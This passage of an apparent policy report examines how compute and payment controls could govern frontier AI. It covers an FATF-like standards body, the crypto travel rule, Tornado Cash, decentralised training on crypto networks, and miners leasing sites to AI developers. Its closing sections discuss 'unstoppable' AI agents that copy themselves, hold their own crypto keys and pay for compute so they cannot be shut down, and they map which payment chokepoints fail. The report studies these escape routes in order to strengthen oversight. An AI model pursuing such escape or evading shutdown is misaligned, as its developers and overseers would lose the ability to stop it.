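| What reviewers examine | laws, supervision and results | mainly laws and executive orders |
| Who watches the customers | banks | companies that supply compute |
| What a listed country loses | easy access to international banking | chips, cloud services and the best models from member countries |

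Companies that supply compute would have the role that banks have under the rules against money laundering. They know how many chips a customer rents and for how long, so they could report an unexplained training run as a bank reports an unexplained payment. If every member country imposed the same duty, a company that reported honestly wouldn't lose customers to a laxer competitor abroad.

This would work best for OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent almost all their compute. Google trains its models on its own chips, so it would be reporting on itself. A secret government programme could also use its own chips, and the body would have no inspectors to look for it, the weakness Iraq exploited in the nuclear system.

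Trager suggests that countries could withhold chipmaking machines, optics, memory and materials from a listed country, as well as finished chips. These penalties are stronger than those most banks can impose, but they also cost the country that imposes them more. A chip company might lose one of its largest customers, whereas a bank that leaves a small market loses only a few customers.

The claim that governments could build the body within months is plausible if it means founding the body and setting its first standards. The Task Force took much longer to introduce penalties. It published its first list of uncooperative countries in June 2000, eleven years after the Paris summit.

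### The travel rule

Crypto is a test of how far such a regime can reach, because the sector grew up largely outside the banks the Task Force relied on. In October 2018 the Task Force extended its recommendations to exchanges and other businesses that hold or transfer crypto for customers. In June 2019 it specified that governments must license or register these businesses, supervise them, and make them identify their customers.

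Crypto businesses also have to follow the "travel rule", which banks already applied to wire transfers. When a customer of one exchange sends more than about $1,000 in crypto to a customer of another, the first exchange has to give the second both customers' names and wallet addresses, along with a further detail about the sender, such as a home address or national identity number. The exchanges check the names against sanctions lists and keep the records.

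A bank transfer can carry this information in the payment message. Putting it on a public blockchain would show everybody the customers' names, so exchanges had to build separate messaging systems. The rule works only if both exchanges follow it. If exchanges with 70% of the business comply, and customers send money without regard to whether the receiving exchange complies, both exchanges comply in only 49% of transfers. With 90% compliance, the figure is 81%.

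The Task Force counted 99 jurisdictions in June 2025 that had passed travel-rule laws or were doing so, six years after the rule appeared. Only 40 of the 138 jurisdictions it had assessed were "largely compliant" with its crypto standards as a whole, up from 32 a year earlier. Wagman writes that more than 120 countries have adopted the crypto framework. Both figures can be right, because many countries adopt the framework well before they enforce it.

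Criminals have continued to use crypto. In February 2026, the Task Force approved reports on the sector's risks and noted that stablecoins made up 84% of illicit crypto transaction volume, according to *FATF Intensifies Global Fight Against $1 Trillion Fraud Epidemic*. Most stablecoins have an issuer that can freeze tokens, but this evidently hasn't stopped criminals from using them.

The travel rule also applies only to businesses. If two people keep their tokens in their own wallets, one can pay the other without going through a company that could collect the data. The authorities then depend on catching the money later, when somebody converts it to dollars at an exchange.

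### Tornado Cash

Tornado Cash, a program on the Ethereum blockchain, makes that later check much harder. A user deposits a fixed amount, such as 10 ether (Ethereum's currency), along with a fingerprint of a secret number. The program pools many users' deposits. To withdraw her 10 ether to a new wallet later, the user sends the program a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that she knows the secret number behind one of the deposits without revealing which one. She also has to publish a second number, which prevents her from withdrawing the same deposit twice.

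The developers gave up their ability to change or stop the main pools in 2020. Every computer that stores a copy of the Ethereum blockchain also stores the program and runs it whenever somebody pays the network's normal fee.

In August 2022 the US Treasury put Tornado Cash on its sanctions list, which made it illegal for Americans to use. The Treasury said people had laundered more than $7 billion with it since 2019, including $455 million stolen by North Korean hackers. The website disappeared and use fell sharply, but the pools kept working, and people who knew how could reach them without it.

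Six users sued the Treasury over the sanctions, with support from the crypto exchange Coinbase. The law allows the Treasury to block foreign "property". In November 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that an unchangeable program isn't property, because nobody can own it or keep others from using it. The judges noted that North Korean hackers could still use the program despite the sanctions, but left it to Congress to update the law. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025, and a month later a judge in Texas barred it from enforcing them again.

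The authorities have found it easier to act against the program's developers. In May 2024 a Dutch court convicted Alexey Pertsev of money laundering and sentenced him to five years and four months in prison, holding him responsible for designing a tool that hid criminal money effectively. He appealed. In August 2025 a New York jury convicted another developer, Roman Storm, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business. The jurors couldn't agree on the more serious charges of conspiring to launder money and to violate sanctions. Storm asked the judge to overturn the conviction, and in March 2026 prosecutors said they wanted to retry him on the two undecided charges.

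A global regime can therefore make such software inconvenient to use and its developers afraid, but it can't switch the software off. It can also work through exchanges, which can see that tokens have come from a Tornado Cash pool and refuse them. This matters because most thieves eventually want ordinary money. Somebody who trains a forbidden AI model, however, can use it at once, without taking it to any company that would ask where it came from. Controls on AI therefore have to work earlier, when somebody buys or rents the chips.

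### Making access to markets depend on safety

Smaller states could use access to their markets as leverage. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) describes a proposal by Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr for countries such as India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the members of the EU to let AI companies sell in their combined markets only if the companies meet common safety requirements. These would include testing before release and independent audits. The countries would also share testing facilities and a system for reporting incidents.

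Aviation offers an encouraging precedent. In May 2021 the US aviation regulator decided that Mexico's oversight of its airlines fell short of international standards, and barred Mexican airlines from adding flights to the United States. It lifted the restriction in September 2023, after Mexico improved its oversight. An international agency had set the standards, but the United States imposed the penalty, and the airlines needed access to its market.

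An AI company would compare the cost of the rules with the profits it would lose by leaving the coalition's markets. If those markets provided 30% of its profits and the tests cost 3%, the company would accept the tests. If the coalition demanded a year's halt, and losing the lead to a rival would cost the company half of all its profits, it would leave. The coalition can therefore use market access to secure tests and audits, but probably not a pause.

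The company could also sell a tested model in Europe while using a newer one at home, and a rule about sales would not cover that use.

The coalition's members would have to stay together under pressure. The US State Department has been drafting a letter telling allies in American AI initiatives to choose a side in the AI race, according to a Reuters report cited in Logos Press' *Geopolitical rivalry is slowing global AI regulation*. A government that depends on American models and soldiers may decide that safety tests aren't worth a quarrel with the US. Brookings advises smaller states to keep their joint efforts modest and aim for enough choice and bargaining power to avoid subordination. Leicht, in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, wants AI safety advocates in these countries to turn from global governance to national interests.

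Other researchers think some of these countries have considerable bargaining power because they supply the chip industry. Forethought discusses a deal in which they would keep supplying the United States with chips in return for access to frontier AI. In an extreme version, they would demand kill switches on American data centres, to use if the United States withdrew that access. An American government seems very unlikely to agree to this. The deal would also protect the allies' access to AI rather than slow its development.

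### The leaders' call and the United Nations

Smaller states have begun diplomatic efforts. On 21 September 2026 President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway launched a joint statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). It had 22 signatories, including the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa. By the end of October more than 30 political leaders had endorsed it.

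The statement's signatories ask companies for mandatory tests before deployment and independent evaluation, and governments for common standards and shared reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI crosses certain capability thresholds. Nobody has defined those thresholds, and the statement neither binds its signatories nor creates an agency, as Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out. The organisers chose not to ask for a slowdown.

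Stubb personally wants a UN body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to InfoCom's *22 χώρες ζητούν διεθνή εποπτεία της AI υπό ανθρώπινο έλεγχο* (2026), but he left the form open because some governments distrust the UN. Støre sees the G7 and G20 as more focused forums for advancing the talks. If the new institution is to "enable verification" as the nuclear agency does, it will need inspectors, so it will take much longer to set up than Trager's body.

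AlgorithmWatch, a civil rights group in Berlin, thinks any global deal would take too long. Its director, Matthias Spielkamp, says in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* that the EU and the US government could act now by enforcing existing European legislation and laws against hacking. He thinks the threat of prison for executives or fines in the billions would soon end the companies' irresponsible behaviour. Such penalties could deter some recklessness, but courts would usually act only after the harm had been done.

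The UN's record supports his point about time. Its members have discussed autonomous weapons since 2013, and efforts to negotiate a binding treaty recently suffered another setback, according to Goldberg's *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN*. The General Assembly could create an AI agency but couldn't force a country to obey it. The Security Council can issue binding orders, but the United States and China can each veto them.

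The UN can still do useful things that smaller groups can't. Its scientific panel on AI issued its first thematic brief in September, and Secretary-General António Guterres invited experts from frontier developers to join its work, according to El Balad's *في أروقة الأمم المتحدة.. إطلاق دعوة دولية للرقابة على نماذج الذكاء الاصطناعي*. Governments that distrust both American companies and Chinese officials might accept the panel's judgement that a dangerous threshold was close. The UN also gives poorer countries a say in standards that could later restrict their access to technology.

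The next large opportunity is the AI summit in Geneva in June 2027. LaForge and Orr want smaller states to arrive with a common agenda and establish red lines for frontier AI. Governments could also use a paragraph of the Geneva declaration to found a standards body, as they did in Paris with the Task Force. Another chance is the G20 summit in Manchester in November 2027, where British Prime Minister Andy Burnham hopes to agree a "pact" on AI standards, according to enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*. He would need the approval of both the United States and China, since they belong to the G20.

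Earlier meetings have mostly produced promises. In November 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral signed President Macron's Paris Call, promising shutdown mechanisms. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA considered the document too weak to be effective. Perfil's *El lastre geopolítico de la gobernanza de la IA* notes that 194 states adopted UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics in 2021 and have applied it unevenly. Summits did lead to a network of national AI safety institutes, but under Trump the American institute has moved from safety towards national security and competitiveness.

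### Without Washington and Beijing

Neither the United States nor China signed the September statement. Britain, France, Japan and India were also absent at the launch, according to The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026). Two days earlier, Trump had vowed not to allow the "destruction" of the AI industry. China has started its own organisation, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which 29 countries founded in Shanghai in July without the United States (Washington Examiner, *China built an AI empire for the global south*, 2026). If each power set up its own standards body, each could certify its friends, so a listing would mean little.

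Trager expects the United States and China to join, especially if their trading partners do. American and Chinese companies want to sell AI abroad, and common standards would make that easier. But the comparison with the Task Force is weakest on this point. The United States was a founding member of the Task Force. Banks obey its lists largely because they fear American fines and need dollars, and an AI body without the United States would lack that leverage.

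Other countries would have to apply the pressure. To punish the United States, Taiwan and South Korea would have to withhold chips and memory from the country that helps defend them and buys much of what they make. China already faces many of the proposed penalties, so listing it could take away little more. The Netherlands doesn't sell it the most advanced lithography machines, and the United States restricts its access to the best chips.

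China would have a reason to comply if certification restored its access to those goods. But the United States restricts chip exports partly to keep China's military behind, and better Chinese safety laws wouldn't remove that motive. The United States would have to choose between rewarding China for certification and keeping the export controls, which it tightened in November.

Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, suggests starting with a smaller agreement between the two governments. They would agree on warning signs, such as AI systems doing much more AI research without people or becoming better at manipulating tests. If these signs appeared faster than safeguards improved, specified development work would slow or stop. She wants cheating to be detectable, and damaging enough to the cheater, that each side complies out of self-interest. In her proposal,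 a broader coalition, perhaps the G20, would add lasting pressure but couldn't replace an understanding between the two countries.

The Task Force's record with powerful countries isn't reassuring. It has never put the United States or China on either list. It suspended Russia's membership in 2023, but Ukraine's repeated requests to put Russia on the black list failed. The Task Force decides by consensus, so a large country with a few allies can usually keep itself off the lists.

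The Financial Action Task Force has been evaluating the United States in 2026. Just Security's *The Financial Action Task Force* describes it as one of the few remaining outside influences on Washington. Bullough, in *Can a Task Force set up to punish the little guy*, argues that the Trump administration has plainly broken an American promise to make the ownership of shell companies more transparent. If the evaluators agree and the United States faces no consequences, China will have good reason to doubt that an AI body would hold the two powers to the same rules as other countries.

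A body without the United States or China could still be useful in the rest of the world, which has about 10 to 18% of AI compute. Its members could agree not to rent data centres to foreign developers for training that would be illegal in the developers' own countries, and could report large customers to one another. Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, both important locations for data centres, signed the September statement. Such rules wouldn't slow the leading developers, but if Washington and Beijing later agreed to a limit, developers would have fewer places to evade it.

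## Whether training on crypto networks would escape control

A company that rents out chips can report a suspicious training run only if the run uses its chips. Sceptics of control expect forbidden training to move to thousands of scattered machines whose owners earn crypto tokens for taking part. Satellite images would show no giant building, and there might be no company to order to stop.

Some developers of such methods make this point themselves. *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (2026) says its approach directly attacks the bottleneck that makes compute useful to regulators. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a review of proposals for controlling chips, calls this argument the strongest sceptical position in the literature and warns that frontier training could become physically undetectable within a decade. The Fair Observer opinion article *You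 Don't Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race* (2026) goes further, arguing that every major objection to training outside data centres no longer holds.

Decentralised training means training one model on machines in many places that are linked over the internet. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) distinguishes community networks from large companies that link their own data centres, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.5. Companies have a good reason to do this, since few places can supply several gigawatts of power to one site, as Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* explains. A government can give orders to a company however many sites it has, but a network whose machines belong to many people is harder to control.

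### How scattered machines train one model

Home and office connections are far too slow for machines to exchange results after every training step, as chips in a data centre do. A decentralised network therefore exchanges them much less often. Each machine starts with an identical copy of the model and its own share of the training text. It trains alone for many steps, calculates how much each of the model's weights has changed, and sends those changes to the others. The network averages the changes, and every machine applies the average to the copy it started from. If one machine raised a weight by 0.04 and another raised it by 0.02, both now raise it by 0.03. The machines then start the next round.

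A model with 10 billion parameters, or weights, takes up 20 gigabytes at 2 bytes each. That is 160 gigabits, so sending it at 100 megabits a second takes 1,600 seconds, or about 27 minutes. Computing 100 training steps for INTELLECT-1, a decentralised model of this size, took about 38 minutes, or 23 seconds a step. At these speeds, sending the model after every step would take about 70 times as long as computing the step, while sending it once every 100 steps would take less time than computing them.

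| Steps between exchanges | Time computing | Time sending | Share of time the chips are working |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23 seconds | 27 minutes | 1% |
| 100 | 38 minutes | 27 minutes | 59% |
| 500 | 3 hours 10 minutes | 27 minutes | 88% |

Networks also compress what they send, for example by leaving out small changes and rounding the rest. The network that trained the largest of these models, Covenant-72B, made its messages more than 146 times smaller. Its machines computed for 20 minutes and then exchanged results in 70 seconds.

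The longer machines train alone, the more their copies of the model diverge, and averaging their changes then produces a worse model. The researchers who introduced the method in 2023 found that quality fell only slightly with up to 500 steps between exchanges, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) found a larger drop when it trained a small model on eight machines at home-internet speeds. Going from 100 to 500 steps raised the share of time the chips were working from 36% to 74%, but it also raised the model's perplexity from 18.7 to 22.7 (lower is better).

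Training also becomes less efficient as machines are added. Going from one machine to eight wastes about a third of the compute. Epoch AI calculates that if that pattern continued, a network of 10,000 machines would need six times as much compute as a data centre to train an equally good model.

### What the networks have trained

Several organisations have trained models this way, but not all use tokens. MMLU, the test in the table, consists of exam questions with four possible answers each, so guessing would score about 25%.

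| Model | Organiser | Parameters | MMLU score | Role of crypto in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Prime Intellect | 10 billion | 33% | none |
| Consilience, first run | Nous Research | 40 billion | 24% | a blockchain program coordinated the machines |
| Covenant-72B | Covenant AI | 72 billion | 67% | participants earned tokens on the Bittensor network |
| Llama 2 70B, for comparison | Meta, in data centres | 70 billion | 66% | none |

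The scores come from *Covenant-72B*, a paper by Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), who trained the largest of the three decentralised models. Covenant AI let anyone with suitable hardware join its run, while Prime Intellect and Nous Research admitted only approved participants to theirs.

Bittensor makes this possible by paying for useful work. The network has 128 "subnets", each devoted to a task such as training models or predicting how proteins fold. *Common Risk Factors in Decentralized AI Subnets* (2026) explains that participants called miners do the work and others called validators score it. The network then creates new tokens, called TAO, and gives 41% of each subnet's share to the miners, 41% to the validators and 18% to the subnet's owner.

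Paying strangers to train a model invites cheating, so a validator for Covenant-72B tested whether each miner's changes improved the model. It also checked that the changes helped more on the text assigned to that miner than on other text, a test that a miner who had copied somebody else's work would fail. At least 70 participants contributed over the whole run, with about 17 in a typical round.

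Other Bittensor teams have trained smaller models. *Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)* (2025) reports models of up to 14 billion parameters from one subnet. Gensyn, which has sold its own token, is building a market for machine learning work, though its best-known experiments have had small models learn from one another's answers. In *gpt home why the future of training is decentralized*, Gensyn argues that researchers could publish freely again if they didn't have to earn back enormous computing bills. Its case for decentralisation has little to do with escaping regulators.

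Another run may be larger than Covenant-72B, which claims to be the largest. 0G Labs (2026), a blockchain company, announced that it had trained a model with 107 billion parameters in July 2025, working with China Mobile. But parameters measure a model's size, not how much training it received. 0G Labs began retraining the model in public in March 2026 and promised to release the full results, which should allow a proper comparison.

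Decentralised networks have done better at improving existing models than at creating new ones. Prime Intellect used more than 800 machines for reinforcement learning on QwQ-32B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Most of those machines only generated attempts at tasks, which requires little communication and could still be done on inference-only chips. Nous Research's Hermes 4.3 started from a ByteDance model and finished its training on 24 machines. According to Awesome Agents' *Hermes 4.3*, the model scored slightly higher than a version that Nous trained in the usual way.

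Starting from an open model is an easier way around a training limit than training from scratch, because a network that downloads a strong model can skip most of the expensive work. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts the best open model only six to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber capabilities. If developers stopped publishing such models, decentralised networks would have to train their own from scratch, and they are much further behind in that kind of training.

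### How far behind they are

Covenant-72B matched a model Meta released in 2023 while using about half as much training text. *ImportAI 449*, an issue of Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark's newsletter, described it as a model people would have been pleased to use in 2023 or 2024 but "a bit old fashioned in 2026".

Covenant-72B's training took about 4.8 × 10^23 operations. Fithian's figures for GPT-6 Astra imply roughly 1.3 × 10^27, about 2,700 times as many, if its chips were Blackwells running at 40% of their top speed.

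The gap had been closing. Epoch AI found in December 2025 that the largest decentralised runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, while frontier runs were growing about 5-fold. If both trends held, the networks would catch up in about five and a half years. But progress seems to have slowed. At 20-fold growth, a run about nine times the size of Covenant-72B would have been due by December 2026. Instead, the start-up Pluralis trained an 8-billion-parameter model in June on thousands of different machines, including gaming computers. In September a Bittensor team called Chutes announced another model of that size, trained on gaming cards for $6,500, according to BrandingBuzz.Agency's *Distributed AI Takes Center Stage as Exploit Summit Charts Bittensor's Next Chapter* (2026). These runs matter because they used ordinary hardware, but they don't narrow the gap in scale.

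A worldwide pause would make it much easier to catch up, because the frontier would stop moving. The table starts from the 2,700-fold gap.

| Yearly growth of the largest decentralised run | Time to catch a frontier that grows 5-fold a year | Time to catch a frontier that has stopped |
|---|---|---|
| 20-fold | 5.7 years | 2.6 years |
| 10-fold | 11.4 years | 3.4 years |
| 5-fold | never | 4.9 years |
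| 3-fold | never | 7.2 years |

A ten-year pause would therefore have to cover decentralised networks too, even though they cannot rival frontier developers today. The table does not account for the compute that such networks waste, which would delay them, or for better algorithms, which would help them reach Astra's level sooner.

It also assumes that the networks can keep finding chips. Epoch AI looked at two large precedents. Folding@home, a project in which volunteers lent their computers to simulate proteins, had enough computing power at its peak for a training run of about 2 × 10^25 operations in 100 days. That is far less than Astra used, but twice the threshold at which the European Union's AI law adds safety duties. Bitcoin's network contains about $30 billion of equipment, and the same amount spent on AI chips could support a run of about 3 × 10^27 operations, more than Astra used.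 Even so, Epoch AI thinks decentralised developers are unlikely to gather enough compute for a frontier training run this decade.

Token payments at their present level couldn't fund a training run as large as Astra's, which used the equivalent of about 250,000 H100s. Bittensor creates about 3,600 TAO a day, worth $1.2 million at the March 2026 price of $345, and miners receive 41% of that. Even if all 128 subnets gave up their other work and trained one model together, the miners' share would rent about 10,600 H100s at $2 an hour. The price of TAO would have to rise more than twentyfold to pay for a run of Astra's size, and the prices of AI tokens have been falling.

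### Whether anybody could switch a network off

Kryś and colleagues call the worst case the "no off-switch" problem. In a fully decentralised network, machines would coordinate directly with one another, check one another's work and replace any that dropped out. Regulators could shut down one participant after another without stopping the training run. *Bittensor Protocol* (2025) quotes Bittensor's founders describing something similar, with a token that resists censorship and miners who can work anonymously anywhere in the world.

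The existing networks are far from escaping control. Covenant-72B's participants exchanged their results through storage run by Cloudflare, an American company that has to obey court orders. Each participant also needed at least eight Nvidia B200s, which are expensive data-centre chips. Bittensor itself depends on a few identifiable organisations. According to Blockworks' *Bittensor Token Transparency Filing*, one foundation runs the computers that maintain the blockchain, and only a small group can upgrade it.

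Covenant AI, the team behind the largest run, left Bittensor in April 2026 and accused Jacob Steeves, the network's co-founder, of keeping control while promising decentralisation, according to The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026). TAO fell 15% on the news. The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* reports that Steeves denied one of the charges, that he could suspend payments to a subnet. He has published a plan to make the network fully decentralised by about December 2027. If the plan succeeds, regulators will have fewer people to approach than they do today.

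Governments would still have some financial influence over the network. Most miners need ordinary currency to pay for electricity and hardware, and governments could order the large exchanges to stop trading the TAO token. That would probably lower the token's price and drive away miners who take part for profit, but it wouldn't stop volunteers or a government that wanted the model for itself.

### What this does to coverage

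Decentralised training spreads chips out but doesn't reduce the number needed. A control system that relies on finding large buildings would miss them, but one built into the chips would not. Under Buterin's scheme, for example, industrial chips like Covenant-72B's B200s would need weekly permission, while the gaming cards in the Pluralis and Chutes runs would be exempt.

Training on crypto networks currently has a tiny effect on a control system's coverage. Twenty participants with eight B200s each had the equivalent of about 400 H100s, less than 0.001% of the world's stock.

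If a network needed six times as much compute as a data centre, as in Epoch AI's extrapolation, matching Astra would take the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s, about 3% of the present stock, for five months. A control system that missed 10% of the world's chips would leave enough for such a run, although the organisers would have to bring almost a third of the missed chips into the network. If the system missed only 1%, they would need every missed chip for about 15 months. Near-complete coverage would therefore still make a frontier run very difficult, but less so as algorithms improved.

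Networks could exceed stricter limits much sooner. The limit in MIRI's draft treaty, 10^24 operations, is only about twice what Covenant-72B used, so an openly organised network could exceed it in its next large run. Rahman (2026), in the MIRI paper *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, is also concerned about secret training by a single well-funded developer. His simulations suggest that such a developer could exceed every compute threshold in current laws and proposals without using a large data centre. He acknowledges that these results extrapolate from small experiments to models 10 to 300 times larger, so the costs at the top of the range are very uncertain.

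### Proposed responses

Rahman recommends combining several measures. The most important is a registry that follows each chip from sale to disposal, with location checks for new ones. Decentralised training needs more chips than ordinary training, so a registry covering most chips would be hard to avoid. It would work less well for older chips, which can't report their location.

He also recommends rewards for whistleblowers, since operating hundreds of sites takes many more people than operating one. The US financial regulator already pays informants 10 to 30% of the penalties that result from their reports, and the US Senate has passed a bill that would apply a similar system to illegal chip exports. Inspectors could follow up on reports at short notice. Tax and procurement records would also help, because a training run above the highest current threshold would require billions of dollars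 of hardware. Rahman also recommends changing the rules so that whether a group of chips must be registered depends on its memory as well as its speed.

He rejects limits on internet speed and monitoring of internet traffic. Speed limits would burden everybody, and he doubts that either measure would stop a determined developer.

Kryś and colleagues put more emphasis on the companies that rent out chips. They want these companies to identify their customers and share information, so that nobody can divide a large run among several providers without at least one of them noticing. They also suggest that export controls focus more on memory and networking equipment. But they see benefits in decentralised training too. It could let hospitals or car makers contribute to a model without handing over private data, and could keep a few companies from controlling all advanced AI. They argue that governments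 may not need to intervene if the networks stay well behind the frontier and society has time to prepare defences.

The companies' choices support the view that data centres remain more attractive. After its large decentralised runs, Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-3 in a centralised setting. *Rewriting Prime Agent in Rust* (Thomas, Müller and Karten, 2026) reports that by October 2026 the company was selling computing power and running thousands of AI agents for its own software work on GLM-5.3, an open model from the Chinese developer Z.ai. Regulators can easily find a company with a website, employees and paying customers.

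### Bitcoin miners as landlords for AI

Many Bitcoin mining companies now rent their sites to AI developers, which concentrates computing in large facilities, whereas decentralised training spreads it out. The companies built these sites with cheap power, and AI developers are short of electricity. Bitcoin mining machines can't train AI models because their chips perform only one kind of calculation, so developers value the sites for their land, buildings and, above all, grid connections.

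On 1 December 2026 the miner Hut 8 announced an 18-year, $7.2 billion data centre lease with an unnamed frontier developer. The site already has about 200 megawatts of grid power, and Hut 8 expects to finish building by mid-2027, according to The Block's *Hut 8 signs 18-year, $7.2 billion data center lease* (2026). At about 2 kilowatts for each Blackwell chip, including cooling, that is enough power for 100,000 chips, roughly the number that trained GPT-6 Astra. An earlier Hut 8 project in Louisiana will support Anthropic, with Google guaranteeing the lease. International Business Times' *Hut 8 Shares Jump* reports that the company's AI agreements cover about 1,530 megawatts of utility capacity in total. By the same estimate, that could power more than 750,000 chips, compared with the 160 or so used at a time to train Covenant-72B.

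Core Scientific has moved further away from mining. It earned 92.5% of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 from renting out data-centre space and power, almost all of it to one AI infrastructure company. In Bitcoin We Trust's *A Bitcoin Miner Sold 3,374 BTC and Kept Just 32* adds that the company paid $444 million in August for a neighbouring site in Oklahoma with agreements for up to 440 megawatts. Amir (2026), in *A top data center provider is spending $500 million*, reports that the data-centre developer AiOnX has paid $500 million for a large stake in the miner Genesis Digital Assets and plans to turn the miner's sites into AI data centres.

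Regulators can reach such sites easily. The buildings can't move, and they need permits and a utility that can measure their power use. Hut 8 and Core Scientific are listed companies, so they must disclose large contracts to investors. Core Scientific's accounts show that it charged its tenants $57.6 million for electricity in one quarter. A government could use public filings and grid connections to identify many of the sites capable of frontier training.

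A landlord can't tell from the electricity bill whether a tenant is training a model or running one, so inspectors would still need the tenant's own records.

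## AI agents that hold cryptocurrency

Leasing a data centre takes a long contract, but some companies sell smaller amounts of computing to any buyer who pays in cryptocurrency, and that buyer can be software. An AI agent that earned enough to pay for its own computing might keep running after its developer wanted it stopped.

Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, call such systems "unstoppable autonomous agents". Their 25-author review, first released in June, comes from the Initiative for CryptoCurrencies and Contracts (IC3), a network of university and industry researchers. The review defines the term as autonomous agents that cannot be shut down. They may also have a crypto wallet, social media accounts and other tools, but the definition doesn't require these. Somebody could release such an agent on purpose, or an agent built for ordinary work could escape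 its test environment and copy itself.

Much of the review covers less alarming subjects, such as using AI to find faulty blockchain programs. Its co-editor Ari Juels said in a University of Bern release (2026) that combining AI and crypto naively "can be like soldering Jell-O", because crypto programs follow exact rules while nobody fully understands AI models.

### What researchers have seen so far

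Some of the abilities such an agent would need already exist. Allen and colleagues cite METR's finding that the length of the tasks agents can complete alone has doubled about every seven months since 2019. They also cite experiments in which models made working copies of themselves on the machine running them. Agents have sometimes got past their developers' limits, most seriously in the July attack on Hugging Face.

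The review still describes models copying themselves onto outside computers as out of reach. In the tests it cites, models completed many of the individual steps but not the whole sequence, and they had particular trouble with identity checks. Those tests used earlier models, so this limit may no longer hold, or may not hold for long.

The remaining claims are projections. The review argues that an agent with a badly specified goal could cause unintended harm, and that agents with very different goals might all gather money and try to stay running, because both help with almost any goal. It lists how to detect and stop an unstoppable agent among its open research questions.

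The closest real case is Spore.fun, a project launched in 2024 and described in *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026). Its agents have their own wallets and social media accounts, issue tokens to pay their running costs, and create successor agents. Some survived and others died out. An agent of this kind can keep its keys in a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor, so that even the person who deployed it can't extract them or sign on its behalf. But people usually deploy such agents to make money, and keep a separate set of owner's keys.

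Perhaps few AI agents earn money on their own yet. According to The Defiant's *IC3 Paper Finds Most AI Agent Platforms Show No Evidence*, IC3 researchers surveyed more than 1,900 projects and found that most AI-agent crypto platforms showed no clear evidence of an AI trading by itself. The projects' tokens were still worth more than $3 billion together.

An AI agent that pays for its own computing can run only until its money runs out. Running a large open model on eight H100 chips at $2 an hour each would cost $384 a day. With $100,000 in savings and no income, the agent would last 260 days. If it earned $300 a day, it would lose $84 a day and last more than three years. If it earned more than $384 a day, it could run indefinitely. Freezing the savings of an agent that runs at a loss would stop it when the next bill came due, but a profitable agent would keep running until someone also cut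 off its income.

### Who could refuse a payment

Agents have ordinary reasons to use crypto. As *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) points out, agents have no legal identity, so they can't easily open a bank account. Crypto also suits very small payments. The web's early designers imagined browsers paying a few cents for a page and reserved an error code, 402, for "Payment Required". The idea failed because people found it tiring to decide whether each page was worth the money. An agent can decide instantly, within a budget its owner sets.

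A protocol called x402 now lets agents pay for things over the web, nearly always in stablecoins. Cloudflare has introduced tools that let businesses charge agents in USDC, a dollar stablecoin issued by Circle (Roberts, 2026, *The AI industry 'hates crypto people'*). A shutdown system would therefore have to stop particular agents without closing payment networks that harmless agents use.

When an agent pays for computing, several parties could get in the way.

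| Part of the payment chain | Who could refuse | When a refusal has little effect |
|---|---|---|
| Wallet | the provider, if it holds the keys | the agent holds its own keys |
| Exchange | the company that runs it | the agent never needs ordinary money |
| Stablecoin | the issuer, such as Circle or Tether | the agent's money is in bitcoin |
| Blockchain | the validators who add new blocks | some validators still accept the payment |
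| Computing | the company or person renting out the chips | another seller takes the agent as a customer |

Coinbase has offered agents wallets and stablecoin payments since October 2025, according to *AI Agents and Crypto*. A wallet provider that holds the keys can refuse to sign a payment. If the agent holds the keys, its developer can still build limits into the wallet beforehand. Allen and colleagues suggest spending caps and "circuit breakers" that suspend an agent when it suddenly spends much faster than usual. They think an agent's bad reputation comes too late to protect anyone, because nobody can reverse a blockchain payment.

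US guidance from 2013 treats companies that exchange virtual currency as regulated money transmitters, but not people who merely use it. Financial rules have therefore applied mainly when crypto is exchanged for ordinary money. An agent that earns crypto and spends it directly on computing never makes that exchange. The same gap limits the travel rule.

### Why an issuer can freeze a stablecoin

A stablecoin is a program on a blockchain that records how many tokens each address holds. The programs behind Circle's USDC and Tether's USDT include a list of blocked addresses that only the issuer can change. Once the issuer adds an address, the program rejects every transfer from it, even if the owner signs with valid keys. The issuer also controls the dollars behind the tokens and can refuse to pay them out. Circle and Tether both use this power to enforce sanctions, according to Allen and colleagues.

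Bitcoin has no issuer and no such list. Its network accepts any payment with a valid signature from an address that holds enough bitcoin. Marino and Juels (2025), in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors of AI Harm*, explain that a government would have to control most of a blockchain's computers to halt its payments, which is hard to do. A court can order an exchange to freeze a customer's bitcoin only because the exchange holds the keys.

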